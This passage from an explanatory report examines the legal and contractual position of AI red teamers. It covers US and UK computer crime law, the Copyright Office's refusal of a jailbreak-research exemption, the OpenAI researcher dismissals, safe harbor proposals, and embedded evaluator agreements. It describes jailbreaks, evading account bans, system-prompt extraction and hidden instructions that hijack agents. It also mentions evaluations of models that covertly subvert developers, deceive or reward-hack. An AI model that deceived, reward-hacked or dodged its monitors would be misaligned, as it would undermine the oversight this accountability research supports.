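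The provider could also sue her for breaking the contract's terms, though 600 prompts that she paid for would have cost it very little. Suspending her access is cheaper than suing and takes effect immediately.

### US computer crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. It forbids people to access a computer "without authorization" or to "exceed authorized access". Violations can be crimes, and a company can also sue if it has lost at least $5,000 in a year, counting the cost of investigating. For years, some prosecutors and courts treated breaking an organisation's rules on computer use as a violation. On that view, a researcher who jailbroke a chatbot against its terms might have committed a federal crime.

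The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who use permitted access for a bad purpose. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test.

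While the linguist's account is open, the gate seems to be up, because she enters prompts and reads the answers as every other customer does. But the Court did not decide whether a contract term can close the gate or only a technical barrier can. A provider could therefore argue that its terms put some of the model's answers off limits.

*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), decided the year before *Van Buren*, is closer to AI testing. Academics wanted to check employment websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles and job listings, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal judge in Washington, D.C. concluded that breaking those terms would not violate the CFAA. That reasoning would help someone testing a chatbot for bias, but other courts do not have to follow it.

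Researchers run a much greater legal risk if they keep testing a model after its provider bans them. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company had collected data from Facebook with users' permission. Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but the company got around the block. The federal appeals court that covers California held that the company's access after the letter was unauthorised. A researcher who opens a second account after an explicit ban may be in a similar position, even if nothing she did with the first account was illegal.

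### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results mainly to make that kind of system, or its users, safer or more secure.

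This clearly covers some AI red teaming. If a student finds that a hidden instruction on a web page makes a chatbot reveal another user's messages, that is a security flaw. A chatbot that ranks job applications from women lower than identical ones from men is harmful, but few people would call that a security flaw. The Zulu study falls in between, because the linguist is looking for harmful content, but a safeguard that fails in Zulu is also a weakness that an attacker could use.

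Nearly the same wording appears in an exemption to copyright law for security research. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, argued that this wording could include some biased, discriminatory or infringing outputs. The Copyright Office declined to adopt that reading, so there is little official support for interpreting the policy to cover all harmful content. In the open letter that Stanford HAI describes, more than 350 researchers and advocates complained that security research had safeguards from the Justice Department while research on AI safety and trustworthiness had nothing comparable.

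Under another part of the policy, which may help bias testers more, prosecutors should not bring a case just because someone broke the terms of a service open to the general public. The linguist's risk of federal prosecution is therefore low, even if her work doesn't count as security research. The protection weakens after an explicit ban, because the department treats anyone who has received and understood a clear written order to stop as unauthorised from then on.

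The policy binds only federal prosecutors. It does not stop a state from prosecuting under its own computer crime law or a provider from suing, and the department can change it without Congress's approval. It also does not require a provider to keep an account open.

### Computer crime and consumer law in the UK

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a program or data on a computer while knowing that the access is unauthorised. The Act as passed contained no defence for good-faith research, and security researchers have campaigned for one.

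British courts have also given more weight than the US Supreme Court to rules about which data a person may see. In a 1999 case, an American Express employee was able to open any customer's account, but her job allowed her to look only at those assigned to her. She opened others and passed on the details for use in fraud. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that her access was unauthorised. A jailbreaker's position is different because she sees only answers to her own prompts. Still, a British researcher has less reason than an American one to assume that breaking a provider's terms can't be a crime.

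British consumers have somewhat better protection against sudden termination. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term does not bind a consumer, and a term may be unfair if it lets a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless the company has serious grounds. This might give a hobbyist a few weeks' warning, but it probably wouldn't help a professional researcher, because the Act defines a consumer as someone acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession.

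### The request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 matters to testers because it forbids people to bypass technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Security researchers already have one of the temporary exemptions that the Librarian of Congress can grant every three years on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

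In the rulemaking round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), supporters wanted to extend it to research on other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery. They included a group of academics, the Hacking Policy Council, and HackerOne, which connects companies with hackers who test their systems. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

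The supporters described three barriers that researchers might have to get around: account requirements, limits on how fast a user can send requests, and the safeguards that make a model refuse. They argued that the existing security exemption might not cover tests for bias, and that researchers were abandoning projects because they feared legal action and losing their accounts.

Opponents included an association of app makers and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They said the request was too broad and could reach "any computer under the sun", including disc players with AI features. They also said the supporters had not identified any lock they needed to break. In their view, the obstacle was the terms of service, and the Copyright Office had no power to excuse a breach of contract.

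### The Copyright Office's decision

The Register recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian denied it. The Register accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But she concluded that section 1201 was not preventing it, because providers would still control their own platforms even with an exemption, and the researchers' methods probably did not violate section 1201.

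She considered each of the three barriers:

- **Accounts.** Hacking a login system could violate section 1201. Opening a new account with valid details does not, even after a ban, because the login system is working as intended. Most of the federal trial courts that have considered the point agree.
- **Rate limits.** These do not lock up a work, since they only require users to slow down. OpenAI's own documentation explains how to space out requests to avoid errors.
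- **Safeguards.** A nearly unlimited variety of prompts gets through the filters, so they do not effectively control access. A jailbreak prompt avoids their purpose, but the system appears to process it like any other prompt. Safety training is also unlikely to count as a lock, partly because harmless fine-tuning can weaken it by accident.

The Register decided only that section 1201 does not forbid opening new accounts after a ban. She expressly did not approve of the practice, which could still be unauthorised access under the CFAA.

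She also found little evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. One study had tested jailbreaks on several chatbots but left Baidu's Ernie out of its main experiment because repeated attempts led to account suspension. In her view, the obstacle was suspension rather than copyright law. She reached the same conclusion about Southen. Midjourney had banned him repeatedly, but he had opened more accounts and finished his project, and there was no evidence that the company had threatened him under section 1201. The supporters had also cited Longpre and colleagues' warning that a legal safe harbor would not prevent suspensions, which she took as evidence against their case.

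The Register asked for concrete examples, which may seem unfair because a project that a researcher is too afraid to start leaves few traces. She did not insist on lawsuits or threatening letters, though, only on some objective reason to fear a claim under section 1201. She thought such a claim would probably fail, and she also worried that an exemption could backfire by implying that any test outside its wording was illegal.

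NTIA agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one kind of jailbreak. Developers may train a model not to reveal its system prompt, which is a set of hidden instructions from the provider. NTIA thought that tricking the model into revealing those instructions could count as breaking a lock, so it supported an exemption, including for tests the system's owner had not authorised.

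The Register had strong reservations about going that far. Earlier exemptions had generally covered copies or devices that people had acquired lawfully. This one would mainly have covered other companies' servers, which researchers had no legal right to use. Heavy testing could also impose real computing costs on those companies. She noted that an exemption for authorised tests alone would have been pointless, since they need none.

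Supporters of the petition saw the denial as partly good news. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argues that the reasoning helps researchers by confirming that jailbreak prompts and new accounts do not in themselves violate section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* finds that the ruling lowered the legal risk but fell short of the protection the company had sought. A court could still disagree with the Register, who wrote only that section 1201 claims against researchers were unlikely to succeed on the evidence before her. For now, researchers who receive legal threats can cite her thirty pages of favourable reasoning in their replies.

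### The next rulemaking

Petitions for the next round were due on 24 August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December to submit evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due by 22 March. Exemptions from this round will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

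The existing exemption for security research seems likely to be renewed. Blaze and Bellovin asked the Copyright Office to keep it in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, and the Register of Copyrights intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which will get a fuller review. But the security exemption requires either a lawfully acquired device or the permission of the system's owner, and a researcher using a closed model through an ordinary account usually has neither.

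No exemption could give that researcher her account back. Section 1201 limits what people may do to get past a lock, and an exemption only removes that limit. The provider would remain free to change the lock or shut the service down.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside testers also depend on people inside the company to find the data, explain it and notice when something is missing. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

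The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company later said an investigation had found clear policy violations and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not publish the details. Nolan notes a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company would have good reason to protect.

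The researchers gave a different account in a four-page letter on 8 October and in posts on X. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it once she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

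The three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the misconduct to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

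Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't tell whether the researchers shared something they shouldn't have or the company punished them for ordinary cooperation. Either way, the dismissals could affect outside testing. An employee who has seen a colleague lose his job, which the colleague attributes to his contact with METR, may answer an evaluator's next question more cautiously or send it to a lawyer first. The evaluator would then learn less, even though its agreement with the company had not changed.

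### Whistleblower law

Congressman Greg Casar said that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, was more doubtful, but reserved judgement on the dismissals. In a statement Nolan quotes, he said the law generally protects California whistleblowers when they disclose information to the government, to law enforcement or within their company. He knew of no law that protects disclosure to a private safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

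Bullock's position has some merit, because a government agency has legal duties and its officials answer for how they use what they receive. If employees could lawfully give confidential material to any private group that described itself as a safety organisation, a competitor could set one up to obtain it. But OpenAI had invited METR in and assigned Korbak to deal with it. An employee in his position needs to know which disclosures the company has authorised, and he cannot learn that from whistleblower law.

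California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and adds protections for AI company employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish these employees for disclosing information, or bar them by contract from disclosing it, if the employees reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The protection extends to disclosures about some dangers that are legal, whereas older California law generally requires a suspected violation of a law or regulation.

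SB 53 extends this protection to employees' disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. It does not cover disclosures to private evaluators. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The Act could have protected Korbak if he had taken a qualifying concern to the attorney general, but not if he had taken the same concern to METR.

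Evaluators are not employees of the company they test, so these provisions of SB 53 do not protect them either. A federal trade secrets law helps them a little by giving any individual immunity from trade secret claims for confidentially telling a government official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law. The company could still decline to invite back an evaluator who made such a report.

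### Liability and access compared

None of these laws gives a tester a general right to continued access. British consumer law comes closest, but it may require only notice, and few professional testers would qualify. The others mostly determine whether a tester or an employee can face punishment for what they have done, and do not require a provider to keep serving anyone.

| Law | Does it shield a tester from liability? | Does it keep access open? |
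|---|---|---|
| US contract law, under ordinary terms of service | No; a tester who breaks the terms can face a claim | Rarely; the duty of good faith is a weak limit, and the usual remedy is money |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act after *Van Buren* | Partly; breaking the terms is probably not enough, but continuing after a ban is risky | No |
| Justice Department policy of 2022 | Only from federal charges under that Act; coverage of bias tests as security research is uncertain | No |
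| UK Computer Misuse Act | No research defence in the Act as passed | No |
| UK Consumer Rights Act | Only from unfair terms, and only for consumers | Possibly some notice for consumers |
| Section 1201 of US copyright law | Common jailbreak methods probably do not violate it, so no exemption is needed | No |
| California whistleblower law, including SB 53 | Protects employees who report to the government or internally, not outside testers | No |

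## Safe harbors: promises not to sue and not to suspend

Providers can promise testers protection that the law does not give them. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue, and a technical safe harbor, which is a promise not to suspend accounts. An open letter with more than 350 signatories, which Stanford HAI dates to the same month, also called for a safe harbor.

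The idea came from social media research, for which Alex Abdo and colleagues proposed a safe harbor in 2022. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre made the case for an AI safe harbor to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024).

### The promise not to sue

Longpre and colleagues drafted both promises. In the first, the company promises not to threaten or bring legal action against a researcher who follows its published rules. It treats her work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and makes no claim under section 1201 of copyright law. It also waives, for this research only, any of its terms that forbid the tests. If someone else sues her, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith.

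In return, the researcher must test only the systems the company has listed and report flaws promptly. She must keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if publishing them would break the law. She may not invade anyone's privacy, disrupt the service or destroy data. If she comes across other people's data, she must stop, report it and delete her copies.

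This promise would cover any output the company's usage policy forbids, so it would protect a researcher who got a model to write hate speech as well as one who broke into an account. The company could not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

The promise not to sue would do little to protect criminals who pose as researchers, because it depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who used a jailbreak for fraud would have broken the rules and could still be sued. Brundage and colleagues also reject blanket immunity and would require testers to show that they met the conditions.

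A company's promise can't fully protect even honest researchers, because it doesn't bind prosecutors. In some places, knowingly generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments for clear guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbors of their own.

It is unclear how many AI testers need protection from lawsuits. The paper's closest example of such a lawsuit is OpenAI's response to the copyright suit by *The New York Times*, in which the company alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. But the newspaper had sued first, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat an academic.

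### The promise not to suspend

Under the second promise, the company will make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers. It also promises not to restrict research for being against its interests, to review research proposals independently and promptly, to hear appeals, and to reinstate researchers it has penalised by mistake.

Impostors are a bigger problem here, because a provider cannot take back instructions for a weapon after a supposed researcher misuses them. Suppose a provider closes 10,000 accounts in a month, 20 of which belong to genuine researchers. If 1% of the other users falsely say they were doing research, the provider will receive about 100 false claims and 20 true ones. If researchers had to register beforehand through a recognised institution, and only 0.1% of the other users managed to do so, there would be about 10 false claims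 and 20 true ones.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to tell researchers from impostors. One is for the company to let outside bodies, such as universities and non-profits, decide who gets access. Each body would share its own API keys with researchers it trusts and be responsible for any misuse. They suggest starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing resources with researchers. The University of Michigan set a precedent in social media when it acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's user data.

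The paper acknowledges that a company could choose very few partners or leave out its critics. A university that has to answer for misuse of its keys may also turn down the riskiest studies, which are sometimes the most useful.

Companies that want to keep control of access could instead publish their criteria, reply to applicants within a set time and explain each refusal. A researcher who lost her account could appeal, ideally to someone outside the company. Other researchers could see the outcomes and object if a company kept rejecting legitimate work.

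### One researcher's application and appeal

An appendix to the paper describes a system that combines registration with appeals. Suppose a provider adopts this system and the linguist wants to repeat her Zulu study. She fills in a form with her name, API key, university, colleagues and timetable. She must also list the forbidden subjects she will cover, which are explosives and illegal drugs.

In the fourth week, a filter flags her account. The provider looks up her key, finds the form and checks whether she belongs to a recognised research institution, whether the flagged requests match her plan, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules, for instance by publishing a flaw too early. She passes all three checks, so the provider can exempt her from enforcement. If she had not registered, the provider could have suspended her immediately.

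Two weeks later, she notices that the model answers questions about household chemicals unusually readily, so she adds 40 requests about poisons, a topic not listed on her form. The provider suspends her account and sends its reasons to her head of department. She appeals, and the reviewer asks the department whether it stands behind her work. The department says it does. The paper suggests a time limit for this process, such as 30 days, and she gets her account back on day 24.

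By then, work on both the Zulu study and the court records she labels from the same account has been stopped for more than three weeks. The draft even lets a provider suspend a researcher who passes all three checks, if the provider still has concerns and contacts her institution. The system should make mistaken suspensions rarer and shorter, but it does not rule them out. In autumn 2026, OpenAI took 11 days to restore the account of a security researcher it had wrongly accused of "Cyber Abuse", according to the Chinese news report *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (凤凰网, 2026).

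The poisons example also shows why registration doesn't suit red teaming well. A good red teamer follows up on anything unexpected the model does, so she can't list every subject in advance. If she wrote a vaguer plan, the provider would have less to check her requests against. She also couldn't register a test of the provider's monitoring and keep it secret.

Vetting may also favour people with the right connections. Reid Southen, the film artist whom Midjourney repeatedly banned, is one of the paper's authors, but it lists no institution for him, so he would apparently fail the first of the three checks. Under the paper's proposal, some non-profits would also be accepted, including Masakhane, which works on African languages. Masakhane might vouch for a Zulu speaker without a university post, but Southen would have had to find a group that knew his field. The legal promise avoids this problem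 because it covers anyone who follows the rules.

### What companies promised in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies and found that none fully offered either safe harbor. Anthropic and Meta promised not to sue security researchers, but reserved "final and sole discretion" over who counted as acting in good faith. Google, Inflection and Midjourney had no safe harbor. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its models if testers reported the harmful outputs immediately, but made no explicit promise about lawsuits.

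OpenAI came closest. By July 2024, the safe harbor in the policy for its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, covered research on "model issues", although the company paid nothing for jailbreaks. OpenAI explained that safety problems in a model are not separate bugs that it can fix directly. That is a fair reason not to pay for each one but a weaker reason to leave researchers unprotected, and OpenAI's policy protected this research without paying for it.

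Some companies also ran researcher access programmes, which gave selected applicants free credits or deeper access but often left the others without an answer.

### What they promise in late 2026

Anthropic's promise has hardly changed. Its bug bounty policy of May 2026 rules out legal action against people who, in Anthropic's "sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. The bounty covers Anthropic's code and infrastructure but not jailbreaks. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, likewise excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks but doesn't promise in either document to keep their accounts open.

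Researchers who qualify need Anthropic's written confirmation before they tell anyone else about a flaw. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing, but it sets itself no deadline. OpenAI's 2024 policy at least aimed to authorise publication within 90 days.

Anthropic pays for some jailbreaks through a separate scheme, which researchers must apply to join. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of forbidden questions, here about biological threats. Participants get free access to a test version with the same filters as the company's latest model. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. People outside the scheme can report universal jailbreaks through a form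 described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*.

This access is useful to someone who wants to help Anthropic fix its filters, but it would not suit the linguist, whose study covers other subjects and who needs to publish her results.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty. It pays for reports of several AI-specific problems, including hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent. The hijack must work at least half the time to qualify, even though an attacker could keep retrying a less reliable method. OpenAI also accepts reports on ways to evade its account suspensions and bans.

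Ordinary jailbreaks are again out of scope, but OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risks in GPT-5, and invites researchers to apply. The announcement contains no promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts. SecurityWeek reported that the programme follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with some additions. If those rules still include the 2024 sentence on model issues, people who test for jailbreaks have some legal protection at OpenAI that they lack at Anthropic.

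OpenAI also has a network of outside red teamers, whom it selects and assigns to projects. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year.

Google made a similar choice when it launched a bounty for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the company excluded jailbreaks and alignment problems but still encouraged people to report them. Google had earlier planned to study jailbreaks by giving grants to specific researchers, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*.

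These companies now offer more ways to report a flaw or get paid for one than they did in 2024. But they mostly give permission to study jailbreaks to researchers they have picked, and none of these programmes promises to keep an independent researcher's ordinary account open.

### Standard flaw reports

In 2025, Longpre and a larger group of co-authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which addresses what happens after a researcher finds a flaw in an AI system. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, common rules for researchers, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. It also calls on companies to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbor.

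The reporting tool *FLARE-AI* puts part of this into practice. Its developers compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and incidents and found that the forms had 7 to 53 fields. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but there was little evidence that the companies shared reports, so the researcher had to fill in a form for each.

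With FLARE-AI, a researcher fills in one form, with as few as six required answers, and chooses who receives the report. FLARE-AI's developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports this way.

A researcher who reports a jailbreak to five companies may reveal that she broke each company's terms. FLARE-AI lets her report anonymously, which only 3 of the 12 existing systems did. But if she includes the prompts she used, a provider could identify her by searching its logs for them. The tool's developers still consider safe harbors essential.

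### HackerOne's safe harbor

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. Unlike the Justice Department's policy on security research, the safe harbor clearly covers tests of a model's behaviour, such as attempts to bypass its safety measures.

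HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* also deals with two complaints about the AI companies' own policies. It states that an organisation should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two disagree, both should look to accepted best practice. The organisation also cannot remove the protection retroactively. Once a customer has switched the safe harbor on, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off.

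HackerOne's announcement of its safe harbor for AI research named no adopters. Customers have to opt in to it, whereas the 2022 safe harbor for security research is on by default for new programmes. Anthropic runs its bounties through HackerOne, and in May 2026 HackerOne's record of Anthropic's policy had blank entries for both safe harbors. This suggests but doesn't prove that Anthropic had adopted neither. OpenAI uses a competing platform, Bugcrowd, but could make the same promise in its own words.

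The safe harbor applies only to systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, but many companies build products on someone else's model. A bank that adopts it for a customer service chatbot running on Claude can invite researchers to jailbreak the chatbot and promise not to sue them, but it cannot waive Anthropic's terms.

HackerOne's commitments do not mention account suspension. The exemption from the terms might help a little, since a provider that has waived its ban on jailbreaking can hardly cite that ban to close an account. But the provider could still rely on another clause, such as OpenAI's right to suspend anyone whose use could cause harm. Brundage and colleagues argue that a safe harbor should explicitly cover suspensions as well as lawsuits, and that companies can offer both protections without waiting for legislation.

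### Where the comparison with software security fails

All these promises are modeled on the legal safe harbors in software security, which are common and work fairly well. A researcher who suspects that a home router is insecure can buy one and take it apart. The manufacturer usually can't stop the test, because she owns the router, but it might sue her. A promise not to sue therefore removes most of the threat.

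A promise not to sue protects testers less when an AI model is closed, because the model stays on the provider's servers and the provider can still cut off their access. Websites are a closer comparison, because their owners can also block testers. GitHub, for example, promises not to sue over good-faith violations of its bounty rules or report them to the police, and it grants testers a limited exemption from its site policies.

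A website tester usually needs access for less time than someone red teaming a model. Anthropic's bounty rules, like most such rules, tell researchers to exploit a flaw no further than is "minimally required" to prove that it exists, and one successful break-in may be enough. If a linguist testing a model in Zulu stopped at the first harmful answer, she would know that the model could fail in that language, but not how often, or whether it failed more often than in English. She would need hundreds of attempts to find out.

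AI flaws can also be harder to fix. A company can often close a hole in a website completely, and the tester can then safely publish the details. An AI provider may block one wording of a jailbreak while others still work. If researchers had to stay silent until the problem was fully fixed, they might never publish, so a set waiting period, such as 90 days, matters more for AI than for ordinary software.

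### Whether a court would enforce the promise

No court appears to have ruled on an AI company's safe harbor. In the United States, a promise not to sue would probably hold up fairly well, because a researcher sued over tests the provider had publicly authorised could cite that authorisation in her defence. Even without a formal contract, US courts can enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on if it would be unjust not to.

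A company that has kept "sole determination" over good faith can avoid its promise by deciding that the researcher did not act in good faith. US courts generally expect companies to use such discretion honestly, but the researcher would still have to pay a lawyer to argue that the company had not. HackerOne's version puts her in a better position because she can appeal to a standard that the company does not control.

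The technical promise would be much harder to enforce, because the researcher would have to bring the case herself. She would need to show that the provider had not made "all reasonable efforts" to protect her account, and most of the evidence would be in the provider's files. Even if she won, she would probably get only money, as in any suit over a closed account. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers with false promises, but a researcher can't make it take her case.

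Clearer wording would make these promises easier to enforce. OpenAI's 2024 bounty policy stated that it took precedence over the company's other agreements wherever they conflicted. Without such a clause, a provider that promised not to suspend researchers could still do so under another agreement that lets it suspend anyone. A promise to decide appeals within 30 days would also be easier to enforce than a promise to make reasonable efforts, because a missed deadline is easy to prove.

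Providers can also withdraw their promises. Anthropic may change its bounty policy at any time, although flaws that researchers have already reported remain under the old version. A researcher three weeks into testing who has reported nothing lacks that protection. HackerOne's ban on retroactive removal protects her better, because it covers research she has already done, but it gives her no right to finish the study. A provider could let her finish by honouring every registered study until the end date on its form, even if it closed the scheme to new applicants.

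## Contracts between providers and evaluators

An evaluator, unlike a researcher with an ordinary account, negotiates with the provider before starting work and can ask it to promise access for a set time. Most of these contracts are confidential, but when Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their offices in autumn 2026, the companies and the evaluators publicly described some of the terms.

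### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading AI company to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and how the finished models behaved. He committed Anthropic to this immediately, whatever its competitors did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

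Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they urged the company in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to keep that promise, and asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

The term "employee-like" describes how much an evaluator can see, not how secure the access is. Most American employers can dismiss staff without notice, so an evaluator with the same rights as an employee could lose access just as suddenly.

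### METR's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR staff equipment and workspace. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

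METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only if it falls into narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, such as customer data, material covered by lawyer-client privilege, and details of model architectures. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, provided it doesn't reveal the removed information. For instance, it could write that Anthropic had cut four paragraphs about a model's design and that two of the cuts seemed unnecessary.

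The heavily redacted assessment that METR published in November had looser terms, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR had started that study in August, two months before the announcement, so older terms may have applied. METR's next report on Anthropic should show whether the narrower categories make a difference.

METR got a useful concession for the November report, which includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. But METR found it hard to describe some redactions without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret. A right to comment on redactions is therefore less useful when the existence of the evidence is itself sensitive.

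### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement. Depending on the assessment, evaluators may see model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to the researchers responsible.

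Apollo Research has the broadest brief, with six people for four months. It will examine four claims about subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developers:

- training did not reward it
- strong tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI's own staff were using them
- monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it

OpenAI will supply selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of its interventions in training, and cases that its monitors have flagged. Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

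Under an attestation rule, Apollo Research can't publish anything it learns by talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for nine days in August, Apollo Research needs either OpenAI's confirmation or evidence such as the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the remark, Apollo Research may report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule is sensible because the engineer may have misremembered, but it also lets OpenAI delay or prevent publication of an accurate remark that no records support.

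METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and the developer's system rewards the attempts it scores highly. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments, but only within that run and the access agreed for it. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

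Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its researchers will use their own tools to analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

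Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of any of these agreements. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI had to approve each staff member in advance and could screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

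Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted copy goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

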